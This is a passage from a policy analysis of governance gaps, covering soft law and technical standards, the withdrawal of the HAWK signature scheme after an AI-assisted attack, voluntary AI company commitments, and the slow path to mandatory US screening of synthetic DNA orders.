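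As with any sunset clause, a deadlocked Congress could then let a needed protection lapse. A narrow order on one hazard could safely last longer than a general emergency, ideally until the agency finishes an ordinary rule. If a rule takes about two years even when the agency prioritizes it, an order that expires after one year would leave people unprotected for the second.

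## Soft law, technical standards and private governance

Statutes, treaties and emergency orders need a legislator or an official to act, but companies, universities and professional bodies can agree on rules among themselves and start following them the same week. These rules aren't legally binding, so they can't close a governance gap, but they may reduce the harm while it is open.

Soft law means rules that set expectations but that a state can't directly enforce, such as guidelines and codes of conduct. Technical standards are a detailed kind of soft law, in which a committee of experts specifies, for example, exactly how a cipher must work. Under private governance, a private body sets the rules and decides what happens to anyone who breaks them, as when DNA suppliers voluntarily screen their customers' orders.

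| Why companies comply | How it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Top journals publish stem cell research only if it meets agreed standards | People who work in secret |
| Procurement | A government buys only products that meet a standard | Firms that don't sell to governments |
| Insurance | Insurers won't cover a company that ignores a guideline | Uninsured firms, uninsurable disasters |
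| Liability | Courts treat established practice as the measure of reasonable care | Culprits nobody can find or who can't pay |
| Later law | A statute or agency adopts the standard | Legislators who never get round to it |

Regulators can make a binding rule quickly by adopting an existing standard. The 1970 statute that created OSHA let it adopt many existing workplace standards without the usual rulemaking. OSHA issued its first set in May 1971, five months after the president signed the statute, whereas its later standards took nearly eight years on average. But OSHA found the borrowed rules hard to change. Many of its limits on workplace chemicals come from a list that a professional association published in 1968, and in 1992 a court struck down OSHA's attempt to tighten or add hundreds of limits at once.

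### Marchant's case for soft law

Gary Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021) defends soft law as a response to the pacing problem. Marchant thinks it would be irresponsible to wait for legislation. About fifteen years earlier, he had been in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet in 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law can also apply across borders, and its authors can drop whatever doesn't work.

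The nanotechnology example is weaker than it looks. US chemical law already covered many nanomaterials, and in 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency required companies to report on those they made. Slow legislation also doesn't show that the voluntary guidelines protected anyone.

Marchant accepts that enforcement is a problem. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were met. Companies may comply without such a mechanism, so the figure doesn't measure how many programmes failed. Marchant concludes that soft law works better when somebody enforces it indirectly, as journals and insurers can, and when people see it as legitimate.

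He also says that guidelines work best when companies gain from following them, for instance by making their products compatible with everyone else's. Ciphers meet this condition, since a bank and its customers have to use the same one. A company with a profitable toxic chemical has much less reason to comply, and someone secretly making a pathogen has none.

Critics also doubt the legitimacy of rules that no elected body approved. Emborg raises a similar worry in Verfassungsblog about letting the European Commission amend laws on its own, but points out that the Parliament and the Council can object or take the power back. The Parliament and the Council can't revoke a code that companies wrote for themselves. Standards committees are more open, but taking part takes time and money, which favours large companies. Governments led more of the programmes in Marchant's database than any other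 kind of organisation, so the objection applies to only some of those programmes.

### How long standards take

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. The two formal votes on a draft last 12 and 8 weeks, although a committee can sometimes skip the second.

| Standard | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
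| Typical ISO standard | First proposal | Publication | About 3 years |
| AES, a very widely used cipher | 1997 | 2001 | About 4 years |
| First three US post-quantum standards | 2016 | August 2024 | About 8 years |
| Additional post-quantum signatures | July 2022 | Unfinished | Over 4 years so far |

The dates for the ciphers come mainly from GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, and Physics World. "Post-quantum" means designed to withstand quantum computers. All these standards took longer than the average EU law, which takes 20 months from proposal to signature, and longer than the roughly two years a US agency might need for a priority rule. The comparison is a little unfair for the ciphers, because experts spent much of that time trying to break the candidates. One candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

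Slow standards can also delay a law that relies on them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a company meets the Act's requirements if it follows an approved European standard that covers them. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems. The first group of duties now starts sixteen months later than planned.

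Soft law is therefore faster only in some cases. A few companies may be able to make a commitment by themselves in days or months, but a detailed standard that many parties must agree on takes years.

### The attack on HAWK

Withdrawing a proposed standard can be much quicker than writing one. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove that a message or website is genuine. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam designed it. The team entered it in a contest run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.

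| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | NIST announces the contest |
| 14 May 2026 | HAWK and eight other candidates reach the third round |
| June 2026 | Anthropic sends its attack to HAWK's designers |
| 28 July 2026 | Anthropic publishes the attack |
| 29 July 2026 | The designers withdraw HAWK |

The early date comes from PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025), and the May date from NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). NIST evaluated the candidates for 18 months before advancing HAWK.

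HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To break it, an attacker must work out how two versions of the same lattice match up. The Anthropic researcher working with Claude wasn't an expert on lattices, but Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Exploiting it halves the size of the problem an attacker has to solve.

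For HAWK-512, a version meant for real use, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^150 to 2^108, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells security assessments. The attack needs about four trillion times fewer operations than the best earlier one, but it is still far beyond any existing computer. The researchers did recover a key, in a few hours on one server, for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for attackers.

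HAWK's designers withdrew it about 17 hours after the public post, according to Qtonic Quantum. But they had known about the attack since June, so they had four to eight weeks to check it and decide what to do.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack when they withdrew the scheme. They could act far faster than a legislature, partly because they needed nobody else's permission. No company had to replace HAWK, because it was only a candidate. The designers also had little to gain by keeping it under consideration. NIST had said that any new lattice scheme would have to significantly outperform the ones it had already chosen, or offer substantial extra security. HAWK's advantage was its small size, and restoring its security would have meant roughly doubling the size of its keys.

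The attack was also easy to check, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered a key. In the same project, Claude took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES. That attack needs far too much data to be practical, and two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become a bottleneck as AI produces more such results. Cryptographers discussing HAWK on NIST's mailing list made a similar point, and some wanted AI-assisted attacks to come with proofs that a computer can check.

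Most other hazards don't meet these conditions. When a study finds a chemical toxic, the company selling it could lose customers, so it has a reason to dispute the study. Repeating a long animal experiment to settle the dispute could take years.

### Lattice results and ciphers in use

The response to Anthropic's lattice results in late 2026 was also quick. On 16 November, Anthropic gave the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which published its assessment on 30 November, the day the results came out. The next day, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits posted a detailed explanation for users, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

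NIST could answer within days partly because it didn't have to change anything. According to CIRG, even the smallest versions of the main standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break this way. The panel advised users to combine ciphers based on different mathematics and to build systems that let them swap ciphers quickly. It also wanted NIST to standardise more alternatives, which could take four to eight years, going by NIST's record.

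Ciphers already in use are harder to deal with. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company's researchers, working independently, had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security now depends on. These have nothing to do with the lattice results, and they leave NIST's post-quantum standards intact. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They didn't publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell how close anyone is to a usable attack, or whether the governance gap has already begun.

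In response, the National Security Agency (NSA) issued an advisory on 2 December urging the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum ciphers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Eight large technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, backed the call. The NSA also has buying power. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the agency's existing plan has a deadline of 1 January 2027. From then on, new equipment for national security systems generally has to support the approved ciphers. The NSA announced the plan in 2022, so suppliers have had more than four years to prepare.

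Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to replace their own ciphers in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems sooner. The work could take nearly seven months, even though both companies are rich and know exactly what the weakness is. A hospital with old equipment and few engineers will probably take much longer. Many organisations could still finish before an ordinary US rule took effect, though such a rule may be necessary for those that don't follow the advice.

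### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary AI commitments to the Biden White House on matters such as outside testing and security. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The average for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a copy of a model, was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

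A low score can mean that a company kept its promise without saying so, which is especially likely for security. But a company is under little pressure to keep a promise that outsiders can't check.

Promises to publish something are easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models, and four more joined later. The deadline was February 2025. By late 2025, METR counted twelve companies with such policies, so a substantial minority were late or had not complied at all. Publishing a policy doesn't prove that a company follows it.

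The latest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
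2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

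The Accord's last deadline comes 124 days after the signing. A major US rule would need about that long for its fixed waiting periods alone. Congress also couldn't agree on an AI safety law at the time, so the realistic alternative to the Accord that autumn was probably no national rule.

The companies moved quickly by promising little that anyone can enforce. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the Accord sets no date for finishing the audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms partly as an instruction to companies to police themselves. Neither Microsoft, Amazon nor any Chinese developer signed the Accord. An earlier order, from June 2026, had a similar weakness. It let companies give security agencies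 early access to their models but gave the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

Public promises may still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a company that announced an audit but never commissioned one. The Accord also allows that its measures might later become law. If they do, legislators will be able to look at the auditors' findings. In early December, the deadlines had not passed, so there was no record of compliance to judge.

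### Slowing research voluntarily

Companies can also try to delay a hazard rather than regulate it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. He wanted the time for work on security and on making the model behave as intended.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this six-week pause would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the pause's length. That is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the pause and its competitors haven't stopped. The estimate comes from a model of future AI progress, so the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller.

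A delay of two to three days is shorter than the ten days a US president has to sign a bill. If every leading company had stopped all its research for six weeks, the danger might have come a full 42 days later. That might be almost enough time to pass a crisis statute that nearly everyone supported, since Congress passed the PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks, but it is shorter than the usual 60-day comment period for a single US rule. Amodei's aim was to improve one company's safety work, though, and six weeks may be useful for that even if it gives lawmakers no extra time.

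A company can also keep a dangerous discovery secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with the weaknesses they found in current ciphers. Secrecy gives defenders time to replace the ciphers, as long as nobody else finds the same weaknesses. The companies don't assume that nobody will, and in their joint statement they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding similar ones.

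HAWK gives some idea of how long an attack might stay secret. According to Qtonic Quantum, a draft dated 17 July describes a different, weaker attack on HAWK that another researcher found using OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic had sent its own attack to HAWK's designers in June, so its lead was at least two and a half weeks and may have been a few months. HAWK was an obvious target because NIST had invited people to attack it, so a more obscure weakness might stay secret for longer.

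## A worked example: screening orders for synthetic DNA

A researcher can send a DNA sequence to a company and receive the molecule within days. Scientists use made-to-order DNA to develop vaccines, medicines and crops. Someone could also misuse it to obtain a dangerous pathogen's genetic material without having a sample.

Screening means checking both the sequence and the customer before shipping an order. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any match. The seller also confirms the customer's identity and, if the sequence is dangerous, checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. If doubts remain, the seller can refuse the order and contact the FBI. Most large companies screen voluntarily, but no US law requires every seller to do so.

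### From the first warning to December 2026

In 2002 scientists in New York showed they could build a working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it sent to a house in London. That December, a US government advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards. It also wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that met them. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the slow progress since then.

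| Date | Event | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | The advisory board reports | No |
| November 2009 | Two industry groups adopt screening protocols | No |
| October 2010 | The US health department issues guidance for sellers | No |
| October 2023 | The department broadens its guidance | No |
| April 2024 | The White House issues a framework for federally funded buyers | From April 2025, as a funding condition |
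| October 2024 | The UK issues guidance | No |
| April 2025 | House members introduce H.R. 3029 | No |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a replacement for the framework by August | No |
| December 2025 | The European Commission proposes mandatory screening | Not yet law |
| January 2026 | Senators introduce S. 3741 | Not yet law |
| July 2026 | The House passes H.R. 3029 | Not yet law |
| November 2026 | The White House issues the replacement | Fully from October 2027, as a funding condition |

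The 2024 framework's requirements were due to start on 26 April 2025, nine days before Trump ordered the replacement. The White House then missed its deadline by 15 months, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Trump had also set a November 2025 deadline for a strategy on screening outside federally funded research, but the strategy had not appeared by June 2026.

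The new policy is stricter than the framework. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, whose screening software NIST has verified. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years. But the policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories or suppliers that sell only to private customers.

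H.R. 3029, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), wouldn't bind them either. It would direct NIST to research better screening and bring together companies, universities and other organizations to agree on best practices. NIST would report to Congress within 18 months of the group's first meeting.

S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or the machines to make it to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. It could provisionally add newly discovered dangerous sequences through a faster procedure. Auditors would test companies at random, and a court could fine a company that broke the rules up to $750,000. A similar House bill, H.R. 10197,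 followed on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). Both bills were still pending in mid-November.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. The increase shows growing interest, but the list includes letters, reports and bills that never passed. The only statute on the list is a 2022 California law about what the state's universities buy.

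The UK's guidance is voluntary. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would make screening mandatory, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. If the act takes the EU's average of 20 months from proposal to signature, it will become law in August 2027. Mehta and Hopkins also expect it to be adopted that year. Companies may get more time before they have to comply.

### When the gap began

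US law already covers some misuse of synthetic DNA. Anyone who possesses certain dangerous pathogens, or the genomes of some viruses, needs federal permission. Under a 2004 statute, making the smallpox virus without authorisation carries a prison sentence of at least 25 years. But US law does not require all sellers to check their orders.

If the poliovirus experiment marks when specialists could first have misused synthetic DNA, the gap has lasted 24 years. AI can't have lengthened it by bringing the hazard forward, because the hazard existed long before today's AI. But AI could make each further year of the gap more dangerous by enabling more people to do the work. Some researchers argued in the 2010s that hands-on skill was an important barrier to misuse. Epstein and colleagues think language models could lower that barrier substantially.

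AI could also help someone create a new pathogen, which would start a new gap. AI can speed up reading, design and planning, but people still have to make the organism, grow it and test it in a laboratory. By the biomedical estimates discussed earlier, a three-year project might finish one or two years sooner if only the mental work sped up.

If S. 3741 were already in force when a new pathogen appeared, the Commerce Department could provisionally add the pathogen's dangerous sequences to the screening list. Without such a law, no list would be mandatory for every seller.

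### When S. 3741 could take effect

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and S. 3741 will lapse unless it becomes law first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants sponsors to merge it with H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the next Congress. The following estimate assumes that they try:

1. Sponsors introduce matching bills in both chambers on 15 January 2027.
2. The Senate takes 148 days, the median for Senate bills that pass, and finishes on 12 June. The House, whose median is 98 days, has already finished.
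3. The president signs the bill in late June.
4. The Commerce Department uses the full year it has and publishes the final rule in late June 2028.
5. If the rule counts as major, it takes effect 60 days later, in late August 2028.

Other assumptions give different dates:

| Assumption | Law signed | Final rule | Rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress adds S. 3741 to another bill this month | December 2026 | December 2027 | February 2028 |
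| Median passage time, Commerce meets its deadline | June 2027 | June 2028 | August 2028 |
| Median passage time, Commerce takes two years | June 2027 | June 2029 | August 2029 |
| Passage as slow as H.R. 3029 in the House, Commerce takes two years | April 2028 | April 2030 | June 2030 |

Commerce could also finish early. The fixed waits in rulemaking total only about four months, so if the president signed the law in June 2027 and Commerce had a finished draft that day, a binding rule could in principle be in place by late October.

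August 2028 is an optimistic estimate, since it uses the median for bills that pass, and most bills don't pass. Agencies also often miss deadlines. In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to produce specifications and guides for screening, and it hadn't finished them when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But NIST now has to write screening standards for the new White House policy, and Commerce could reuse them.

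AI could save some of this time. In the August 2028 estimate, about 19 months pass between the bill's introduction and the day the rule binds. If drafting and analysis take six of those months, and AI makes that work ten times faster, the total falls to about 14 months. The five months saved are a small part of the twenty years since the advisory board's report.

### Why there is still no general rule

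A lack of expertise was a serious obstacle at first. The advisory board found in 2006 that scientists disagreed about how to identify dangerous sequences. Four years later, a National Academies study concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. The health department therefore rejected requests for an official database of dangerous sequences. Expertise is a smaller problem now. An international standard for screening has existed since 2024, and NIST has developed ways to test screening software.

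Officials also preferred voluntary guidance because they could update it easily and wouldn't need to set up a regulator. A 2015 study found that compliance was widespread, which probably made a law seem less urgent.

The delay in replacing the 2024 framework is harder to justify. The White House wrote the original six months after Biden ordered it, but took 18 months to write the replacement. Neither document needed a vote in Congress, so legislative procedure can't explain the difference. The new policy is more demanding, which may explain part of the delay. Mehta and Hopkins also report that cuts to staff and budgets stalled biosecurity work at the health department. Screening was probably a low priority for the administration, which also had too few people to work on it.

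H.R. 3029 seems to have waited mainly for time on the House floor. A committee approved it the day after it was introduced, according to the official record on GovInfo, but the House didn't vote on it for almost 15 months. The Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) records a debate with no speeches against the bill. The House passed it by voice vote under a streamlined procedure that party leaders could have used much earlier.

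The House's passage of H.R. 3029 is weak evidence that it would pass S. 3741 as easily. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* praises H.R. 3029 for improving biosecurity "without new federal mandates", but S. 3741 consists largely of such mandates.

Still, S. 3741 has unusually broad support outside Congress. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). DNA companies have a commercial reason to support a law, because companies that screen compete with others that save money by not screening. Trump is also less likely to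 veto the bill than most new regulation, since he has asked for a plan to extend screening beyond federally funded research.

The remaining disagreements are about cost and scope:

- **Cost:** Companies told the health department in 2020 that screening was taking up a growing share of their costs, because DNA was getting cheaper while expert reviewers were not. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a UK-focused analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. They support mandatory screening, and a figure like this depends heavily on how likely one thinks an attack is.
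- **Which sequences to cover:** A broad list catches more dangerous orders but also flags more harmless ones. The April 2024 version of the White House framework covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen or toxin source. After comments, officials narrowed it in September to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity.
- **Whether screening is needed:** Some researchers think existing oversight of laboratories is enough and consider screening requirements largely for show.

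It's hard to tell how much these disagreements matter in Congress, because S. 3741 has had no floor vote. In April, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the American Institute of Physics's tracking page for the bill, listed one cosponsor and no action since its introduction. The main constraint seems to be low priority, but disagreement would be the better explanation if leaders scheduled a vote and the bill's supporters then couldn't agree on which sequences to cover.

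Congress should also write the definitions carefully. The 2004 smallpox statute covered any virus with more than 85 percent of the smallpox virus's gene sequence. That arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine, and DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order could make them party to a serious crime. Two years later, the advisory board recommended repealing the provision.

### Comparing the routes

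S. 3741 combines a new statute with delegation. In the table, delegation means using powers that agencies already have.

| Route | Speed | Coverage | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute (S. 3741) | August 2028 if Congress acts at a typical pace | All companies selling to people in the US | Audits, court orders, damages up to $750,000 |
| Delegation (White House policy) | Fully in force in October 2027 | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Loss of certification or funding |
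| Emergency power | Days or weeks after officials decide to act | Probably only listed pathogens and some of their genetic material | Existing penalties |
| Voluntary standard | In use since 2009 | Companies that choose to join | Mostly reputation |

Voluntary screening is the only one of these that already reaches many private customers, but its quality is uncertain. In a 2024 test, 36 of 38 companies were willing to fill orders for DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus that the researchers thought they should have refused. The main industry group, which included 12 of the 36, called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders were connected to well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A company might reasonably trust such a customer more than a stranger, so the test probably exaggerates how easily a stranger could have bought the same DNA.

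The White House policy will probably be the first binding general screening requirement to stay in force for long. Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of worldwide synthetic DNA purchases at 30 to 40 percent and cite an estimate that the government funds about 75 percent of US life sciences research. If federally funded researchers made 75 percent of US purchases, the policy would directly cover about a quarter of the world market. The true share is probably lower, because drug companies also buy a lot of DNA. But a supplier that has to screen orders from federally funded customers may decide to screen all its orders.

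The share of orders covered is also a poor measure of safety. Nearly all customers are legitimate, and the few who aren't have a reason to avoid suppliers that check. S. 3741 would therefore protect people much better, even if it raised the share of orders covered only modestly. It would still leave out US companies' sales to customers abroad, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants a merged bill to include.

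An emergency power would help least before an attack. The health department can restrict a new pathogen immediately, but skipping public comment doesn't give an agency authority over ordinary DNA orders if no statute grants it. After an attack, Congress could probably pass a screening law within weeks, but that would be too late for the first victims.

The best plan is therefore to use several routes together, each of which can go ahead without the others. Companies should keep screening voluntarily, the White House policy should cover federally funded buyers from October 2027, and Congress should pass a statute for everyone else.

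### Assumptions that would change the answer

The White House policy is the fastest route to a binding rule only if it stays in place. A president can revise it without Congress, and NIST's work on it depends on funding. If a president withdrew it before October 2027, as happened to the 2024 framework, S. 3741 or its successor would probably become the earliest binding US rule. Most buyers would then depend on voluntary screening until at least 2028.

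Screening might also become less effective. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio strongly supports it, but Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that new laboratory techniques and AI agents have already forced changes to the funder's strategy, and accept that screening may one day protect less well than they had hoped. Screening software can also improve quickly. In 2025 researchers found that some screening tools missed certain AI-designed sequences, and they helped develop an update that flagged 97 percent of the dangerous ones in a second test. If such updates stopped keeping up with new techniques, the date of S. 3741 would matter less, and governments would do better to put more money into detecting outbreaks and making vaccines.

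The conclusion that AI hasn't lengthened the gap depends on counting from when specialists could first misuse synthetic DNA. Suppose we instead count from when people without specialist training could misuse it, and suppose AI moves that date from 2032 to 2027. A rule that took effect in August 2028 would come more than three years before the hazard without AI, but about a year after it with AI. By that measure, AI would have created the gap.
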